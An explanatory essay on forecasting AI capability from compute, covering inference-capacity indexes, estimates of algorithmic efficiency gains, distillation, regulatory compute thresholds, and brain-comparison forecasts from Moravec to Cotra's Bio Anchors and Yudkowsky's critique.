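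A throughput figure for a chip means little without the speed each user gets. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* publishes a curve for each system that relates total output to speed per request. The company's headline measure is the number of agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting fixed targets. NVIDIA lists these targets as 30, 100 or 300 tokens a second for one large model. A system that supports many agents at 30 tokens a second may be unable to reach 300 for even one.

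### Epoch AI's index of inference capacity

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index. According to its *AI chips*, the index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the fullest account of the index, describes it as an estimate of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision formats.

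By this measure Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, although its 8-bit peak is only about two and a half times as high. Part of the reason is probably that Nvidia links 72 GB300s so closely that they can work as one machine, while H200s usually come in groups of eight. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters might take up 800 GB at 4 bits. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 41 GB per chip for caches. The 72 GB300s have about 20,700 GB, which leaves 277 GB per chip. Each GB300 therefore has nearly seven times as much room for caches as an H200, with only twice the memory. Operators can also spread a model over several H200 servers, but then the chips have to communicate over slower links.

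In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used peak 8-bit FLOP/s as a stand-in for inference capacity would have underestimated the year's growth by a factor of 1.8.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, caused most of the difference. They provided half of the installed peak 8-bit speed but 73 percent of the agentic capacity, or about 2.7 times as much capacity as the other chips for the same peak speed.

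The index is calculated from specifications and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it, a GB300 running the large Chinese model Kimi K3 delivered about half the predicted throughput. An error of that size matters for estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run. It would affect the growth rate much less if older chips fell short by a similar proportion, but a check on one chip can't show whether they did.

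Total agentic capacity is unlikely to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold in the same quarter of 2025, so new supply was already growing more slowly than the total. In Epoch AI's model, each chip in Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, compared with an eightfold gain in the previous step.

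Nvidia's own comparisons show far larger gains. The company claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput of GB300 per megawatt, on one model, at 160 tokens a second per user. That ratio depends heavily on the chosen speed, because the older machine may be near its top speed and able to serve very few users. Such ratios also vary with the model. Nvidia puts the GB300's lead over the H200 at up to 15-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80-fold on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 GB, more than eight H200s can hold, which may explain much of the difference.

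More inference capacity mainly lets more agents run at the same time. Epoch AI argues in an October 2026 essay that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. How much those agents achieve depends on what each one can do. With 4.6 times the capacity, a developer could make 4.6 times as many attempts at each problem. If a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, the extra attempts raise the chance of a solution to about 38 percent. They don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

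## Why the same capability needs less hardware each year

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. By most estimates, the computation needed falls several-fold each year, but the full range of estimates is from about 2-fold to about 60-fold. So a forecaster who knew exactly how much hardware a developer would have in three years would still be very unsure how capable a model the developer could train on it.

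### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a single figure:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical compute, measured in training FLOP, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency compares a developer's methods with those of a chosen starting year. If the methods of 2026 reach a given score with a tenth of the computation that the methods of 2023 needed, their efficiency is 10, and a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has the same effect as one of 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If a developer's physical compute grows 4-fold a year and its efficiency 3-fold, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

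The most direct way to estimate efficiency gains is to compare the training compute of models that reached the same score at different dates. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

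Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated hardware saving from newer methods depends on the target score. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more hardware, so the saving looks small. The same method might need an impossible amount of hardware to reach a hard target, and better methods then seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

### Three estimates for language models

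Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text. They started from Hoffmann's formula, which relates a model's loss to its parameters N and training tokens D, and let both count for more each year:

effective N = N × e^(at), effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since the starting date, and a and b are rates fitted to the data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year. The fit implies that the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3.

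The 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index used benchmark scores instead. Ho and colleagues assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The average Llama slope of 0.39 per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Since k is in the exponent, small errors in it matter a great deal. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

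The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, it finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to show how fast that minimum fell.

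| Source | Evidence | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (95% intervals for three Llama families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score level | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 30,000 (separate score levels) |

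The 57-fold figure depends heavily on one score level, where the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. That trend covers only seven months of 2025 and starts with xAI's Grok 3. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute about a week later, which is too soon for better methods to explain the difference. Without this level, the weighted average is about 25-fold a year. At the level just below GPT-4's score, where the data cover 28 months, the compute needed falls 8.6-fold a year.

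Annual rates of decline in training compute requirements can be absurdly high when extrapolated from short intervals. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a 244-million-fold saving in a year.

### A 10^25 FLOP model three years later

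If the saving stays constant, then

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (yearly saving)^t

The table applies this to a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. The last column shows how long the training would take on one server with eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation, ignoring memory limits.

| Yearly saving | Compute needed three years later | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 100 years |
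| 3-fold | 3.7×10^23 FLOP | 3.7 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6×10^22 FLOP | 169 days |
| 16-fold | 2.4×10^21 FLOP | 9 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6×10^19 FLOP | 4 hours |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year rather than 3, the estimate is half as large after one year and an eighth as large after three. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 50 for this yearly factor in 2025. With that range, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP could need anywhere from 8×10^19 to 10^25 FLOP three years later.

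### Catching up with an existing model

Part of the disagreement arises because MIRI measured how little hardware developers need to match an ability that someone else has already achieved. These developers know that the goal is attainable, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of existing models. MIRI's estimate doesn't measure how much further the leading developer could get with the same hardware, which matters more for forecasting frontier capability.

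The 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year covers only pretraining, while the other two include some of the gains from post-training. Many recent models also score higher partly because they reason at length before answering, which uses more computation after training. Tuning to popular benchmarks and leaked questions can make newer models look more efficient than they are. For these reasons, MIRI's overall estimate for catching up is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

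The statistical approach also has a weakness, because the 2024 formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. This is plainly untrue and could make the estimate much too high or too low. The Epoch AI essay gives an overall guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as shoddy.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

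Experiments on the methods themselves found much smaller reductions in computation, at least for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with and without the main innovations of recent years. Together, the innovations cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

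Scale could account for most of that gap. From 2017, developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In the experiments, a modern Transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's computation to reach a modest loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. The advantage grew with the size of the run. Extending the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these savings:

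- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better split of compute between model size and training text
- 2.6-fold from other innovations, which help about equally at every scale

The total is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP the same innovations save only about 20-fold.

If this is right, some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from buying hardware. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes would have gained more from it each year as its training runs grew. Measured progress would also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of recent mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

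*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If the quality of the available algorithms rises from 10 to 100, a developer with 10 units of training compute stays at a capability of 100, while a developer with 100 units goes from 1,000 to 10,000. A single multiplier can't describe efficiency here, because the gain depends on how much compute a developer has. According to the paper, this bias towards large scale may not be a law of nature, since developers were planning larger training runs and had reason to look for methods that suited those runs.

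The experimental evidence is limited, however. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend over a factor of about 100,000 in compute. The rate could be quite different if the trend changes within that range.

### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between them, which is hard to explain by differences in their designs alone. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data.

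Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, measured the gains from better data and better model design separately. The experiment combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, which is less than the product of the separate gains. Filtering text may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from poorer text too. The experiment also doesn't measure what may be the main benefit of newer designs, that they let developers train very large models without the training breaking down.

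Distillation makes savings even harder to measure. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible token, or it trains on text that the teacher generated. If the next word is "sofa", the teacher might give 40 percent to "sofa", 35 percent to "couch" and almost nothing to "river". The student learns from this one example that "sofa" and "couch" are nearly interchangeable. DistilBERT, an early case described by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

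Suppose training a teacher model takes 10^26 FLOP and training its student takes 10^24. Together they take 1.01×10^26 FLOP, so there is no saving, but counting only the student's compute would make training look 100 times as efficient. If ten students share the teacher, the total comes to 1.1×10^25 FLOP per student.

The right figure depends on the forecast. A company that already has access to the teacher needs only another 10^24 FLOP, but an estimate of the hardware it took to create the ability in the first place has to include the teacher's compute. MIRI, unlike Ho and colleagues, keeps distilled models in its data because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't take a developer far beyond what the best teacher can do.

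### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting. Based on the average Llama slope, a gain of this size would take about 28 times as much training compute if methods stayed the same.

GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published no figure for either model and the comparison rests on outside estimates. If GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it took about 10^26 FLOP. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, from 2024, and got its gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training. GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 2.28 and o3 2.51.

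GPT-4.5 was an attempt to improve capability by scaling up pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing and took it as a sign that larger training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would have put them in the wrong order of capability. This doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering, because reinforcement learning also takes computation, and GPT-5 at its highest setting uses a great deal of it to answer.

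### Consumer hardware and open models

Two of Alibaba's models show how quickly the hardware needed for a capability can shrink. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests when it reasoned before answering. It took about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. At 4 bits per parameter, the older model takes up 36 GB, too much for an RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory, while the newer one takes up 15 GB.

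Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the scores frontier models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in ordinary use may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models of any size, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download, lagged the frontier by an average of about three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

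Even a short lag can mean a large difference in effective compute. If the leaders' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer three months behind has about half as much, and one nine months behind has about a sixth.

A home computer that can run a model can still be far too slow to train it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the training compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 almost 300 years at 40 percent utilisation. Owners of gaming cards can use such models only because a company with a data centre trained them and gave them away.

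### The argument that capabilities will converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training, enough for about 10^20 FLOP at the start, with one whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). They take the loss from a scaling law:

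loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × (effective compute)^(−0.155)

No model can get below 1.7, so the richer developer gains less and less from each increase in compute:

| Years | Richer developer's lead in compute | Small developer's loss above 1.7 | Richer developer's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45-fold | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
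| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in compute keeps widening. With the much flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap in loss would peak after about ten years.

The conclusion that the small developer catches up with the large one depends on using loss to measure capability. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, the gap between them widens. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points on that scale, so a developer whose compute advantage grows 3.57-fold a year would pull ahead by another 0.2 points every year. Leading models as a group gain about 0.55 points a year, so the small developer would fall nearly five months further behind each year.

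Small differences in loss can matter a lot in practice. Only a small share of ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that masters arithmetic barely improves its average loss. Long tasks also magnify small advantages. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps without an error 35 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time. *Meek Models* acknowledges that its argument may fail in competitive settings, where a slightly better player can win most games, and for models trained by reinforcement learning, which can go beyond imitating human text.

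The calculation also assumes that both developers' methods improve by the same amount each year. Gundlach's own experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do, which would slow any convergence.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *Meek Models* reports that the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed, but a model with a low price may still have been expensive to train. When models are compared by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looks constant or even seems to grow, and *Meek Models* calls the data inconclusive. The ten best models in the 2025 ability rankings were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress. But they included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which all have enormous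 amounts of hardware, so the rankings provide little evidence about whether developers with less hardware can keep up.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and so places additional duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure.

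A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different level of capability each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a developer in 2027 can match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2024 with 3.7×10^23 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. A hundred H100s could do that training in about three and a half months. *Meek Models* argues that restricting total compute may therefore fail to stop advanced abilities from spreading. It suggests that governments would need much more capacity to monitor AI systems, or would have to regulate data, algorithms and research instead.

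Distillation adds another difficulty because a student model can stay below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data but doesn't mention the computation used to train the model that generated it.

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is one of the few things a regulator can know before a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips and plan the length of a training run, so it can calculate the total compute before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. The EU's rules make use of this early calculation by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

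The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also a first filter. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It would have to fall about 3-fold a year to keep covering models with the same abilities as in 2024, but rise with the largest training runs to keep covering only the few most advanced models.

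## Forecasts that compared computers with the brain

Better methods keep lowering the amount of hardware a given ability needs, so today's models don't reveal how much computing a machine with human abilities would take. Since the 1980s, several forecasters have taken that figure from biology instead. If the brain's work is a kind of computation, some finite amount of it must be enough for human intelligence. They estimated the brain's speed, extrapolated the price of hardware, and read off the year in which an affordable computer would be as fast:

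years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ speed the budget buys today)

Forecasts of when computers will match the brain's speed look robust because the date depends on the logarithm of that speed. If the estimate of the brain's speed is ten times too low, hardware needs 3.3 more doublings, which moves the date only about five years later if hardware doubles in speed every 18 months.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

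The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job. A human retina seems to detect edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's speed at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. For its memory he allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which gave 100 million megabytes. These two figures fit the ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS that he saw throughout the history of computers.

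The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. By his counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neurons instead of size would give a million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls using neuron counts in the 1980s and arriving at 10^13 operations per second.

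Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. The machine examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. He therefore rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

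Moravec based his forecast on when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost about $1,000. By 1998, AI researchers' machines had reached about 500 MIPS, 17.6 doublings short of his estimate for the brain. Computer power had doubled every two years at first, then every 18 months, and by the late 1990s every 12 months. Those rates give dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

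The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method, measuring hardware in calculations per second per $1,000. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) paraphrases Kurzweil's 2001 forecast. Kurzweil put the brain at 2×10^16 operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much by 2049, which would require a doubling about every nine months for 26 years.

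### What $1,000 bought

Ordinary computers soon fell behind Moravec's schedule. In a later passage quoted on a Foresight Institute page, he rated the personal computers of 2008 as about equal to 0.1 gram of brain. That is roughly 5,000 MIPS on his scale, ten times the 1998 figure. Yearly doubling would have produced a thousandfold increase over the same period.

Graphics cards later caught up with Moravec's forecast. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 gaming card in October 2022 at $1,599, with a 16-bit peak of about 165 trillion FLOP/s. That is about 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000, which matches Moravec's level. The RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999, offers almost the same 16-bit speed per dollar.

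| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputers reach 10^13 operations per second | about 2010 | Reached by 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998: a home computer reaches 10^14 instructions per second | before 2030 | Reached in 2022, if a gaming card's 16-bit arithmetic counts |
| Moravec, 1998: the brain's memory, 100 million megabytes | before 2030 | An RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 |
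| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys 2×10^16 operations per second | 2023 | About 10^14, or 1/200 |

Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 figure, but Japan's Earth Simulator ran Linpack at 3.6×10^13 FLOP/s in 2002.

Moravec's forecast in the second row succeeds only if a graphics card's arithmetic operations count as equivalent to his instructions, but he had a general-purpose computer in mind. A desktop processor with 16 cores at 5 gigahertz, completing four instructions per core per cycle, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his figure. Memory fell even further short because chipmakers increased arithmetic speed much faster than memory capacity, so the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS no longer held.

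### The abilities that were supposed to follow

Moravec expected computers with brain-equivalent processing power to be suitable for humanlike robots. Gaming computers reached that level in 2022, by the generous count, but humanlike robots did not appear then. Graphics cards also gained capabilities after their release without any change in the hardware. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits per parameter, but that model came out in 2025, two and a half years after the card.

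The chess comparison also looks weaker now, because later programs showed that strong chess does not require a fixed fraction of the brain's computing power. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

Moravec also predicted that machines would overtake people first in arithmetic, then in chess and theorem proving, and last in locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The first two stages broadly fit what happened. In the last group, conversation turned out to be much easier relative to physical skill than he expected, since language models can discuss almost any subject while robots are still clumsy at housework.

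He correctly expected large computers "at the factory" to process the training data and owners to receive copies of the result, which his critics sometimes overlook. He thought the factory computers would have perhaps 1,000 times the power of the computer in a robot, but this greatly underestimated the ratio. Colossus 2 has about 7 million times the peak 16-bit performance of an RTX 5090. He also thought nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. But AI companies have spent far more than that on computers for training, because they can sell copies of one trained model to millions of people.

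### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, replaced the single figure with a range. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's workings closely enough to reproduce what it does.
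- The functional method scales up from a part that software can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method uses physics and the brain's energy supply to set a maximum.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. One way to get that range is to assume 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, with 0.1 to 1 signals a second through each and 1 to 100 operations per signal. He trusted the functional method less because its possible starting points have drawbacks. The retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and scientists don't know exactly what the visual cortex does.

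The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about 3×10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most 7×10^21 operations a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21. For both estimates, he assumed enough memory and bandwidth and the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He also noted that it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is sufficient than that it is necessary, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

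A single H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing speed needed to match the human brain. The million or so H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Abilene site total about 10^21 FLOP/s, a level he thought unlikely to be needed. If he is right, computers are already fast enough to run a humanlike mind, and something other than speed is missing.

### Counting communication instead of arithmetic

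Because moving data often limits a computer more than arithmetic does, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer benchmark measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a large random network. For the brain, AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, treated each signal crossing a synapse as one traversed link:

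TEPS = number of synapses × average signals per second through each

The estimate for the brain was 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). With 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses, this implies that each synapse carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second. Sequoia, the fastest computer on the TEPS benchmark at the time, reached 0.23×10^14, near the bottom of that range.

With this measure, researchers don't have to decide how many arithmetic operations a neuron performs. Neurons send most long-distance messages as electrical spikes, which researchers can count. But the calculation assumes that following a link in a computer does the same job as a spike, and it leaves out communication inside neurons. It also compares networks with different structures, since each point in the benchmark has about 32 links and each neuron has thousands.

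AI Impacts estimated that computer hardware with brain-level communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. It expected the price to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

### From running a mind to training one

Running a trained system takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify one image. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", on this difference. The report estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

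Cotra used several biological quantities, or anchors, to guess how much training compute this would take. One is all the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Another is the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Between them are anchors for training a neural network of roughly brain-like capacity:

training compute ≈ network's FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

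Cotra called the seconds per example the horizon length. It is how long the network must act before it can learn whether it did well. A word-prediction error shows up at once, but a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. The table shows how much the horizon length matters, using 10^16 FLOP/s for the network and 10^13 examples, the figures Yudkowsky attributes to the report. The results are rough illustrations, because Cotra worked with probability distributions rather than single values.

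| Anchor | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 1/500 |
| Neural network, one second per example | 10^29 FLOP | 200 times |
| Neural network, one week per example | 6×10^33 FLOP | 12 million times |
| Neural network, one year per example | 3×10^36 FLOP | 6 billion times |
| All animals' nervous systems during evolution | more than 10^40 FLOP | more than 20 trillion times |

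According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability across the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to find when each amount of computation would become affordable. The review *Biological Anchors* lists her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

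### How one growth rate moved the date

Some inputs to Cotra's forecast can already be checked, though the forecast as a whole can't be scored until its dates arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, using a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025 on a related model by Tom Davidson. Cotra came fairly close on developers' spending and the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, a threefold gain.

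Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, whose results imply a gain of 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached, and because reaching it might require advances in vision, language and movement together. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

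A simplified calculation shows the effect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the distance to be covered as about twelve powers of ten:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with threefold algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Changing the algorithmic rate alone removes nine years, almost the whole difference. A tenfold error in the brain's speed would move the date by only about two years at Cotra's growth rate. The brain's speed, which looks like the most speculative part of the calculation, therefore mattered much less than the algorithmic rate, which came mainly from one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating such rates as single values instead of ranges, which made its results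 look too certain.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, but this forecast is untested. Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely, and the amount of compute required is a guess.

Models trained with more computation than the smallest anchor, the 30 years of brain activity in the table, have not transformed society. Google's PaLM used 2.5×10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the anchor. The anchors with long horizons may be too high. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about three hours in METR's tests and probably took about 10^26 FLOP to train. By the formula above, three hours per example would require 10^33 FLOP, ten million times as much. The two horizons differ, because METR tests finished models, while Cotra's formula uses the wait for feedback during training. Still, models learned to do tasks lasting hours without anything like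 10^13 examples of that length.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this method entirely. His essay is a dialogue with partly invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so what they say in it is not evidence of what either believed. His main argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation differently too.

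In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. Knowing the brain's speed doesn't help them estimate the other two, because the brain is a single design, produced by evolution without any of the researchers' methods.

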